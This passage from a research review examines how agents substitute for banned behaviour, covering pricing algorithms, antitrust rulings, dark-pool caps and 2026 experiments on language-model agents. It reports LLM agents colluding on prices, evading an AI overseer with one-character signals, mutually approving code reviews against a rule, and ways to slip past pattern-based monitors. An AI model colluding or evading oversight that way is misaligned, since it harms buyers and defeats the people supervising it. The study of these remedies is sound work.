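For the first network, the penalties reduced successes that broke the norm by 90.6 percentage points and increased successes that followed it by 1.3. As diversion ratios, compliant successes replaced about 1% of the lost norm-breaking successes, and failures replaced the other 99%. For the second network, the split was about 5% and 95%. Frequent waiting may explain many of the failures. The comparison also removed both penalties at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the penalty for breaking the norm.

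The older studies are less informative about how common each outcome is, because researchers have more reason to describe a clever substitute than a penalty that simply worked. Box surfing and the gift attack became well known because they were surprising, whereas the penalty that apparently stopped hiders from running away attracted little attention. Agents can clearly find substitutes, and in hide-and-seek and Go many of these were very close to the penalised behaviour. But nobody can estimate how often this happens by counting published examples. That would take a study that chose its penalties in advance, trained agents for long enough in many environments, and reported every result.

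## Pricing algorithms after one route to high prices is closed

US law has long tried to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that this approach relies on finding explicit collusion, and that many sellers now leave their prices to software that learns from the market. The two sellers in the earlier example could keep prices high without messages, by matching each other's prices and threatening to stop if undercut. If software can learn to do the same, a ban on messages may leave prices high.

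### The pricing game and the collusion index

In the repeated Bertrand game, firms set their prices at the same time and customers decide what to buy. The firms then see one another's prices and the next round begins. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a version with two firms whose products differ slightly. Each unit costs 1 to make, and customers choose according to the logit model described earlier. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is:

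q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price is what someone who owned both firms would charge. The collusion index measures how far the average price has moved from the first to the second:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

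With 100 potential customers, the model gives these figures:

| | Price | Each firm's profit per round | Index based on prices | Index based on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive** | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Halfway** | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| **Monopoly** | 1.92 | 33.7 | 1 | 1 |

Calvano and colleagues use profits in the formula instead of prices. This gives higher values for prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, because profit rises quickly at first as the price increases, then levels off near the monopoly price.

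The two firms' combined profit is highest at the monopoly price, but each can earn more in a single round by undercutting the other. If one firm cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92, it would earn 41.2 in that round, and the rival's profit would fall to 20.1. High prices last only if something makes this price cut unattractive.

### High prices without instructions to collude

Calvano and colleagues had a separate Q-learning program set each firm's price. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. It started by choosing at random and gradually shifted to whatever had earned the most. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages.

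The programs' profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. If both firms charged the same steady price, those profits would correspond to about 50% to 72% on the price index. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. After one lowered its price, both charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the old level.

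The programs charged roughly competitive prices when they couldn't punish a rival's price cut. Programs with no memory, which couldn't respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Punishment was a weaker deterrent for programs that gave much less weight to future profits, and their profit index fell from over 80% to 16%. More competitors also reduced collusion, although it was still substantial with three or four firms.

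At one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy. That would take more than 2,000 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day, though the programs started raising prices much earlier.

Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 in almost the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact that its competitor was also software.

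Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. A regulator who read the two versions would have trouble guessing which was worse for customers, and a ban on telling software to collude would cover neither. Prices also rose above the competitive level in a later test with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

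The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. They tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. To test whether the prospect of a price war affected their choices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

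### Taking away the private channel

Sellers couldn't communicate in either of these experiments, so the results can't show what happens when sellers lose a way to communicate. The agents in Anthropic's simulated market, described earlier, agreed on price floors when they had a private channel and matched prices on a public listings board when they didn't. Using the channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which part of the market each seller would serve.

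Anthropic compared separate conditions rather than banning messages after a group of agents had started using them to collude, so the result shows that a close substitute was available but not that agents switch to it. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, so we can't calculate the collusion index for each condition or say how much of the increase remained without messages. Its explanation is that copies of the same model tend to act alike, which weakens competition. If so, the agents on the public board may have matched prices simply because they reasoned the same way.

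In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), the sellers had less success without messages. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. In each round, sellers posted the prices they would accept and buyers posted what they would pay. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the average of their bid and asking price. A lot cost sellers 80 and was worth 100 to buyers, and Agrawal and colleagues took the midpoint, 90, as the competitive price.

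In some sessions, an AI overseer read the sellers' messages and scored them for signs of collusion. In others, sellers received a message, supposedly from their chief executive, saying the company was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if their margins were poor.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages allowed** | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | 451 |
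| **No messages** | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | 613 |
| **Messages and overseer** | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | 365 |
| **Messages and pressure from the chief executive** | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | 378 |
| **Messages, overseer and pressure** | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | 450 |

Removing messages lowered the average price by 2.81, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. The overseer lowered it by 4.28, and those intervals don't overlap.

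The overseer's restriction is especially relevant because it began partway through a session. If the overseer gave the messages its highest score for collusion, sellers were limited to five characters per message from then on. Some sellers responded with symbols such as "~" and "↓", which seem to have meant "hold your price" and "lower it". One-character messages worked poorly for coordination, even though they are a very close substitute for longer ones. The sellers' asking prices spread out and the price of metal fell.

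The sellers could see one another's asking prices, much as Anthropic's agents could see the listings board, so public prices alone don't always lead to collusion. The results may differ because collusion wasn't very profitable in the metal market. The buyers could refuse to trade, and average profits were lower with messages than without, although they varied a lot between sessions. Sellers who gain little from colluding have little reason to look for another way to do it. The two experiments also used different models and market rules.

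The benchmark of 90 is slightly arbitrary because, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, all of them would be willing to trade at any price between 80 and 100. A price below 90 therefore doesn't prove that the sellers were competing, but the differences between conditions are still informative.

The overseer made almost no difference when the chief executive also demanded high margins. The threat of losing a trading licence stayed the same, but the sellers had a stronger reason to keep prices high.

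### High prices without threats

If sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, a regulator might ban pricing software that uses this strategy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a way to stop Q-learning programs from settling on such strategies. Its guarantee covers only high prices that depend on threats of retaliation, and only if the programs settle on a stable strategy.

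*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can be high even if neither seller's software contains a threat. In the paper's model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which over many rounds earns almost as much on average as the best single price would have. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to set prices against it.

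For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, the customer will pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller tosses a coin each day and charges 10 for heads and 4 for tails, whatever the first seller does. The first seller's algorithm can charge just under 4, sell every day, and earn almost 4 a day. If it charges just under 10 instead, it sells only when the coin lands heads but earns almost 5 a day on average, so it learns to charge just under 10.

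The second seller makes the sale at 4 on the other days, for an average of 2 a day. The customer pays about 7 on average, although competition would normally push the price close to zero. Both sellers are better off, and neither has threatened the other, since one chooses prices by tossing a coin and the other charges whatever earns the most.

The second seller could earn more for a while by charging slightly less than the first every day. But the first seller's algorithm would then learn to charge less too, and both sellers' profits would shrink. A rule that treated this response as a threat would forbid a seller to cut its price when a rival does, and competition requires such cuts.

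Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only a small general lower bound on prices, but their calculations suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. They also show that neither seller can gain by switching to a different algorithm if the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition.

Regulators could still set rules for how pricing software learns. If both sellers' algorithms meet the stricter condition, prices become competitive. In the simplest version of the game, prices also become competitive if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms. But the rule has to apply to every seller. In the example, the first seller's algorithm is unobjectionable, and prices are high because of what the second seller does.

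*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that this isn't collusion, because collusion requires at least two parties to depart from competition and here only one seller does. The distinction matters in court, but the customer pays the same price whether or not it counts as collusion. Even a well-enforced law against collusion might not cover this behaviour.

### A penalty on above-average prices

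A penalty could instead depend on the prices themselves. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested such a penalty on two competing platforms that each charge both buyers and sellers and use Q-learning programs to set prices. Each platform lost an amount proportional to how far each of its prices exceeded the average of the two platforms' prices.

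Chica and colleagues tried this in two settings where users strongly benefited from having other users on the same platform. Without the penalty, the profit index was above 0.7 in both. With a moderate penalty it fell to about 0.3, the level in markets where users didn't affect one another. Larger penalties could push profits below the competitive level, so a regulator would have to set the penalty separately for each market.

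This is a large improvement, but the penalty doesn't apply when both platforms charge the same high price. If one platform charges 5 and the other charges 3, the average is 4, and the first platform incurs a penalty for being 1 above it. If both charge 5, neither incurs a penalty, even if 5 is the monopoly price. The penalty probably works by discouraging either platform from raising its price first.

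Platforms that raised their prices at the same moment would avoid the penalty completely. They could also take turns, with one raising its price by 0.01 and the other then matching it. The first would be only 0.005 above the average until the other caught up. The programs in the study had to choose from a fixed list of prices, so they could not try very small steps.

Chica and colleagues also found that collusion generally fell when customers had better alternatives to both platforms. In four settings, the index was at least 0.55 when the alternatives were poor and about 0.3 when they were good. They suggest that better public transport could reduce collusion between ride-hailing companies. Better alternatives make high prices less profitable however the companies coordinate, and so do marketplace rules that reward price cuts.

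### What US law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute from 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. High prices harm buyers, but they don't violate Section 1 without an agreement, even if competitors' prices rise together.

Courts are now deciding when using shared pricing software amounts to an agreement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued an important ruling in July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. Hotel guests had sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, which provided their pricing software. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sent the software its private data on prices and occupancy. The software combined this with competitors' data and recommended room rates, which the hotels accepted 90% of the time.

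A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because it found no claim that the software pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that the allegations, if true, could support a finding of price-fixing. It also kept the rule that plaintiffs need signs of an agreement beyond similar pricing. For example, the guests alleged that the hotels kept rates high when rooms were empty, even though more guests would have meant more money from gambling.

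Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to let such a case proceed past a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas casino-hotels and Cendyn. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a consensus is emerging that a case can proceed if plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the software company sensitive private data and that the software pooled it to recommend prices. Without these allegations, courts are likely to dismiss claims that the competitors had an agreement with one another. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit drew a similar line, accepting that firms can have independent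 business reasons to use pricing software.

The closest substitute is therefore software that uses only public prices. Hotels could keep the same supplier, stop pooling private data and let the software track the rates that competitors advertise. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed only their competitors' past prices and their own profits. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 would have left the same gap, because it would have banned only pricing algorithms that use private competitor data or were trained on it. Chica and colleagues point out that their own programs would have remained legal.

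Public prices may be a worse tool for collusion than pooled data, just as single characters were worse than full messages. A hotel could use private occupancy figures to see whether a competitor has empty rooms and may be about to cut its rates. Without those figures, high prices might be harder to maintain. But the opinion also cites research in which better predictions of demand make firms more tempted to undercut one another, so losing the figures could instead make high prices easier to maintain.

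Neither the court rulings nor the simulations measure how much of a real price increase would remain after a ban on pooling. According to the guests' complaint, the Atlantic City hotels charged 25% more in 2022 than in 2019 and rented 5% fewer rooms, but all of them were using the software in both years. To measure substitution, researchers would need to follow room rates after the hotels stopped sharing data and compare them with rates at similar hotels that had never shared it.

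## Prohibitions, penalties and repaired incentives compared in language-model agents

Four experiments from 2026 reran the same situation with language-model agents under different rules to see which remedy worked best, something no court can do with the Atlantic City hotel market. Two of them simulated markets, one had agents check each other's code, and one had agents divide up jobs. Together they tested written rules, penalties, rewards for reporting collusion, and changes to the conditions that made collusion worthwhile.

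### Rules and warnings without a penalty

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) paired firms run by language models, each making two products. In every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product.

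The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's sales exceeded the competitive level. They tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs in each condition. With no rule, half the runs showed severe collusion.

In a second condition, the firms' instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices, but set no penalty. Severe collusion fell only to 44.4%, and the average score fell from 3.10 to 3.02. Grok-4 Fast's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each model average comes from 15 runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

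A warning did more in Garra's experiment, where DeepSeek-V3.1 set both firms' prices in the pricing game of Fish and colleagues. Garra tried both versions of the instructions from that game, one of which led to much higher prices, and then added one of three remedies. These were a hidden charge, a third seller, and a warning to the agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. The table gives the collusion index for the last 50 of 300 rounds.

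| Remedy | Index, more collusive instructions | Runs above the competitive price | Index, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| **Warning** | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| **Damages-style charge** | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| **Third seller (different benchmark)** | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

The warning more than halved the index under the more collusive instructions, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. With seven runs per condition and only one model, even the gap between the warning and the charge could be due to chance.

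Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether instructions prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that a simple instruction not to collude pushed GPT-5-mini agents' prices below the competitive level, close to cost. The same model colluded more under a written prohibition in the Cournot market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high even when told not to collude.

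The type of collusion may explain part of the disagreement. An agent told not to collude on prices can comply by charging less. In the Cournot market, a firm that specialises in the product it makes most cheaply may seem to be following ordinary good business practice, even if specialisation is explicitly prohibited.

### Penalties for a list of patterns

In their third condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added enforcement. Software checked the firms' output for four patterns: sudden changes in the same direction, output that stayed too similar between firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and suspended it as a last resort. Before each round, every firm read a notice giving its status, its rival's status and advice on how to return to good standing.

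Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs and the average score fell to 1.82, and results improved in all six pairings. The software issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms mostly had to experience sanctions before they changed. About a quarter of runs still showed strong or severe collusion.

The rules didn't change why dividing the market was profitable. They added a penalty when software detected one of four listed patterns. The paper presents this as mechanism design and contrasts it with prohibition, but the successful remedy was itself a monitored list with penalties. Such a list can miss a substitute. One obvious substitute, listed in the written prohibition, is for both firms to make less of everything.

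In the original version of this game, each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. A product's price is 100 minus half the firms' combined output of it.

| | Output of own cheaper product | Output of the other product | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| **Dividing the market** | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
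| **Both firms cutting output in proportion** | 38.2 | 21.8 | 70 | 1,582 | 0 |

Dividing the market earns each firm 356 more than competing. The lowest fine would take 630 of a firm's profit, so a firm that expects to be caught should stop. If both firms cut their output of every product by the same proportion, buyers pay the same high price of 70, and each firm still earns 138 more than in competition. Each firm's product mix and market shares stay as they were in competition, so the score is 0. A sudden joint cut might set off the check for synchronised changes, but a gradual one might not. Proportional cuts would also be consistent with the notices, which advised firms to diversify across products.

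Nobody can tell from the scores whether the firms did this, because the scores use the same two measures of market division as the monitoring software. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rule, which is some evidence against a complete switch to another form of collusion. But fines also reduced profits, so the fall doesn't show that buyers paid less.

The researchers had also chosen the fines and other settings in pilot runs, partly by checking which ones reduced severe market division in the same game. They collected new runs for the final comparison, but the system may work less well in a market it wasn't tuned for. They acknowledge that firms might learn to game the system's fixed thresholds.

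### A charge that rises with the price

Garra's hidden charge depends on prices, so it applies however the firms keep them high. It uses damages like those in Harrington's model. Software estimates the chance of detection from average prices over the last 25 rounds, and raises the estimate if prices have risen recently. It multiplies this chance by the firm's accumulated damages and subtracts the result from the firm's profit.

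With Garra's settings, two firms that both held a steady price would earn the following in each round:

| Price level | Profit before the charge | Charge | Profit after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive (index 0)** | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| **Moderately high (index 0.4)** | 29.1 | 2.2 | 26.9 |
| **Monopoly (index 1)** | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The charge makes the monopoly price less profitable than competition, but moderate collusion still pays. Firms that fully understood the charge could have kept the index near 0.4. The agents' index ended at 0.080, so their prices fell further than the charge alone can explain. The agents never learned the formula and saw only their reduced profits, and their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. More capable agents might work out how much collusion the charge allows.

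The agents still followed each other's prices under the charge, and in their notes they often described stable coordination at around 1.47, the competitive price. Matching at that price does buyers little harm. But agents that still match prices might raise them together again if the charge ended. Garra did not test this.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't show that agents would punish a price cut. The agents may instead have misread the market, which calls for a different remedy. Garra's charge could have worked by making collusion less profitable or by leading confused agents to try lower prices, and the index can't be used to tell which.

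Charges don't always have such a large effect. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested fines set by a language model in a similar pricing game and found they made only a minor difference.

### Adding a seller

Garra's third remedy changed the market by adding a third seller, which ignored the other two and chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each round, close to the old competitive price. Under the more collusive instructions, the two original firms charged 1.73 on average with no remedy, 1.51 with the charge and about 1.33 with the third seller.

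The index of −0.367 isn't directly comparable with the others because Garra recalculated the scale to account for the additional seller. Another seller lowers the competitive price for the original firms from 1.47 to 1.39, and the price that would maximise their joint profit from 1.93 to 1.56. Part of the fall in prices is therefore the ordinary effect of more competition. The firms also priced below the new competitive level, so they earned less than they could have. Garra doesn't treat this as an ideal outcome for a regulator.

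A third seller that prices strategically might not lower prices. Keppo and colleagues put two to five patient sellers, all run by DeepSeek-R1, in a similar market. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Garra's newcomer couldn't join any collusion because it didn't respond to anyone's price, whereas a third language model could.

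Making the sellers less alike also reduced prices in some cases. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

### Why collusion can outlast its reward

In the market experiments, the remedy was in place from the start. Real regulators usually arrive after collusion has begun, when the agents already have a history together. Cahyono (2026) tested this case in *Sticky Collusion*.

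Two agents repeatedly tested pieces of code and then judged each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log of the partner's tests. These logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but each message could hold only 200, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. An agent earned 10 points if it judged its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judged the agent's work correctly. But accepting usually earned more than rejecting, because the work was usually sound.

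Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents just after their second collusive episode, then continued each history under different remedies. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Remedy | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
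| **Unexplained penalty of 10** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Penalty of 10 with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Rewards stop, and agents are told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Rewards stop, and past chat is deleted** | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| **Rewards stop, and all memory is wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was too small to be a fair test of penalties in general. When both agents' work is sound, mutual acceptance earns each of them 20 points, or 10 after the penalty, and mutual rejection earns nothing. An agent that rejects alone avoids the penalty but loses the 10 points for a correct judgement, so it gains nothing by switching. Agents also had only four episodes to respond, compared with 300 rounds in Garra's game.

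The audit message kept the penalty the same but told agents they had broken the rule by accepting without the complete log. This greatly reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

Most pairs continued to accept each other's work after the rewards for doing so ended. Pairs that had never earned rewards never colluded, so the rewards had started the behaviour but weren't needed to maintain it. With the rewards gone, neither accepting nor rejecting work earned anything, so the agents' only reason to stop was the rule. A reward for following the rule might have worked better.

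Memory kept the collusion going, because each agent could reread its earlier acceptances, the reasons it had given for them and the messages it had exchanged. Deleting all of these records ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only some usually didn't. GPT-6-Luna depended on the messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part Cahyono removed. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes after ten episodes without rewards.

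Replacing one agent therefore only partly solved the problem. When the rewards stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its judgements, depending on the model. When the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one colluder, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't reliably prevent this.

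Repairing the channel was the most successful remedy that left memory intact. Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs. An agent could then accept good work without breaking the rule, so the rule no longer conflicted with the rewards. To check that the agents used the logs, Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work. Its partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini.

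These figures measure something different from the percentages in the table, which show how often agents accepted work that was usually sound. The agents might also have rejected obviously faulty work before the repair. In another small test, GPT-6-Luna agents that were already colluding accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases when the partner admitted doubts about it. Their "collusion" was mostly a way around an impossible rule, which made it unusually easy to fix compared with a cartel that profits from high prices, where there is no such rule to repair.

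Tests of the same model also gave some evidence against substitution. GPT-6-Luna agents that had been colluding never lied to an auditor to protect a partner. When Cahyono replaced the impossible rule with one that required only the last line of the test results, the agents followed it.

### Paying agents to report a scheme

Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) discusses how designers could adapt leniency and rewards for whistleblowers to AI agents. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for robots and other agents that share physical tasks.

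Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first to report a planned scheme receives the deposits of all the other members, so in a group of n agents with deposits of D, it gets (n − 1)D. Suppose the group could take all the available work, for a total profit of G. Each member's share is G/n, so reporting pays at least as much as colluding when:

D ≥ G / (n(n − 1))

If G is 10,000, a deposit of 500 is enough to break up a group of five, but breaking up a pair takes 5,000. Smaller groups are harder to break up because each member gets a larger share of the profit and there are fewer deposits to collect. Liu and colleagues base their recommended minimum deposit on pairs.

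The system was tested on ten simulated agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. Groups of two to five agents could collude by deferring to one another over tasks or by physically blocking agents outside the group. Without deposits, all three language models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped colluding completely with a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek with 2,000. At the most random setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in all three models.

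Liu and colleagues then removed the reward but kept the penalty, so a reported colluder still lost its deposit. With a deposit of 500, GPT's collusion rate was 67%, compared with 53% when reporting earned a reward. Under the penalty alone, DeepSeek's rate fell as the deposit increased, but rose again above 3,000 and reached 53% at 4,000.

They take this as proof that punishment can't sustainably deter collusion without a reward. One model's behaviour is weak evidence for such a general claim, and it's unclear why a larger penalty would encourage anyone to collude. But a reward has an obvious role in deterrence, because it can raise the chance of detection. If nobody gains by reporting, agents may expect nobody to report, which makes even a very large deposit fairly safe.

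The risk of retaliation also affects collusion. When Liu and colleagues removed reporters' anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Colluders could make each member put up collateral and take it from anyone who reports the group. Anonymity is meant to prevent this, but it can't in a group of two, because the member who didn't report knows the other did. A larger group could agree that everyone loses their collateral after any report, which would deter reporting even if nobody knew who the reporter was.

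Rewards can tempt agents to make false reports, so a reporter must also pay a deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't behave as described. In the simulations, false reporters ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents. This check doesn't stop an agent from proposing a scheme just to report whoever joins. It also relies on a manager who can recognise collusion.

Unlike a list of forbidden patterns, a reward for reporting can cover new methods, because any agreement has members who could reveal it. It is weak against tacit collusion, which involves no agreement. Sellers who match one another's public prices, for example, have no conspirators to name or secret messages to hand over. Rewards for reporting could therefore push agents from explicit agreements towards tacit collusion. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this with the two forms of collusion they studied.

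### Telling, charging and redesigning

Telling agents not to collude had the least predictable effect. It made one model collude more in the Cournot market but pushed the same model's prices close to cost in another game. Information was more useful when it explained a real penalty, as Cahyono's audit message did for GPT-6-Luna. The notices in the Cournot market may have helped in the same way, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test the fines without them.

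Charges worked best when they were large enough and based on the harm. Cahyono's penalty only cancelled an agent's gain from accepting, and two of the three models hardly responded. The fines in the Cournot market were larger, and market division fell sharply, but the fines were based on the form of collusion rather than its effect on buyers. Garra's charge was based on the overcharge, so it would also apply to firms that restricted their output in proportion.

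Redesign had the largest effect in both experiments that compared it with a penalty, although each experiment measured redesign on a different scale from the other remedies. Cahyono knew that the message limit caused the problem, and Garra could add a seller who was certain not to collude, advantages that regulators often lack. Even when the cause is known, changing incentives may also require resetting what the agents remember.

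None of the four experiments fully measured what replaced the collusion it reduced. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could start by comparing total output and prices, before fines, across their three conditions. If output rose to the competitive level under enforcement, the sanctions reduced collusion. If firms stopped specialising but output stayed low, they had found another way to collude that the monitoring software missed.

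## Traders, airlines and bidders after one practice is banned

Share trading in Europe comes close to providing the comparison that the Cournot experiment lacked. Researchers can compare how much of a stock's trading took place on each type of venue before and after a ban, and so see where the banned trading went. Airline fares and auction bids are also recorded in detail, but it is harder to tell what would have happened to them without the government's intervention.

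### Dark pools and the volume caps

If a pension fund tried to sell a million shares on a public exchange, other traders would see its orders and offer less before it had finished selling. To avoid this, it can use a dark pool, a trading venue that doesn't show orders in advance. Dark pools usually match buyers and sellers at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on a public exchange. Regulators worried that public prices would become less accurate if too much trading moved to dark pools.

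In March 2018 the European Union began to enforce two caps on dark pool trading. If dark pools together had handled more than 8% of the trading in a share over the previous 12 months, none of them could trade it for six months. If a single pool had handled more than 4%, only that pool had to stop. Large trades were exempt, and the minimum size to qualify ranged from €15,000 to €650,000 depending on the share. The first suspensions under the 8% cap covered 736 companies.

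The caps applied to trades that relied on a legal waiver from showing orders in advance, and some venues reveal very little without needing that waiver. A periodic auction gathers orders for about a tenth of a second, publishes the price and volume at which they would trade, and then matches them. It can do this many times a day and shows nothing in between, yet the law treated it as transparent. Traders could also use systematic internalisers, which are banks and trading firms that fill clients' orders from their own holdings. Venue operators saw the caps coming and introduced new ways to trade with little transparency. They could make money by doing so, which meant traders didn't have to invent a substitute themselves.

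Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, studied 1,082 shares, 614 of which were suspended from ordinary dark-pool trading under the 8% cap. That trading had made up 5.25% of all trading in the suspended shares and fell to zero. Total trading didn't change significantly, so traders had moved their business elsewhere. The table shows the ban's estimated effect on other venues' shares of trading.

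| Where trading moved | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Periodic auctions** | 1.3 |
| **Continuous trading on public markets** | 1.0 |
| **Systematic internalisers** | 0.8 |
| **Dark venues for large trades** | 0.6 |

Continuous public trading received about 27% of these gains and less transparent venues received the rest, so most of the trading that left dark pools went to close substitutes.

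### How much of the shift came from the ban

These gains are relative to what would have happened without the ban, which nobody can observe. Continuous public trading lost ground in the suspended shares after the ban began, but this can still count as a gain because the fall was smaller than in other shares. *Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), published by the UK's financial regulator, found that the public markets' share of trading fell by 0.5 percentage points in suspended UK shares and by 2.0 points in the others. Using a formal comparison, the paper estimated that the ban produced a gain of 1.3 points.

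That reasoning works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban. Even before the ban, the suspended shares belonged to smaller companies than the rest and were more often British. Johann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to unsuspended shares that resembled the suspended ones. They also compared shares just above the 8% cap with shares just below it. The gains for periodic auctions and large dark trades were still clear in that comparison, but those for public markets and internalisers could have been due to chance.

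Another check comes from 24 shares that had exceeded the cap but escaped suspension in March 2018 because of faulty data from trading venues. Trading in these shares did not shift significantly in March. After the regulator corrected the data and suspended them in April, periodic auctions and internalisers gained significantly. That delay would be hard to explain by anything other than the ban.

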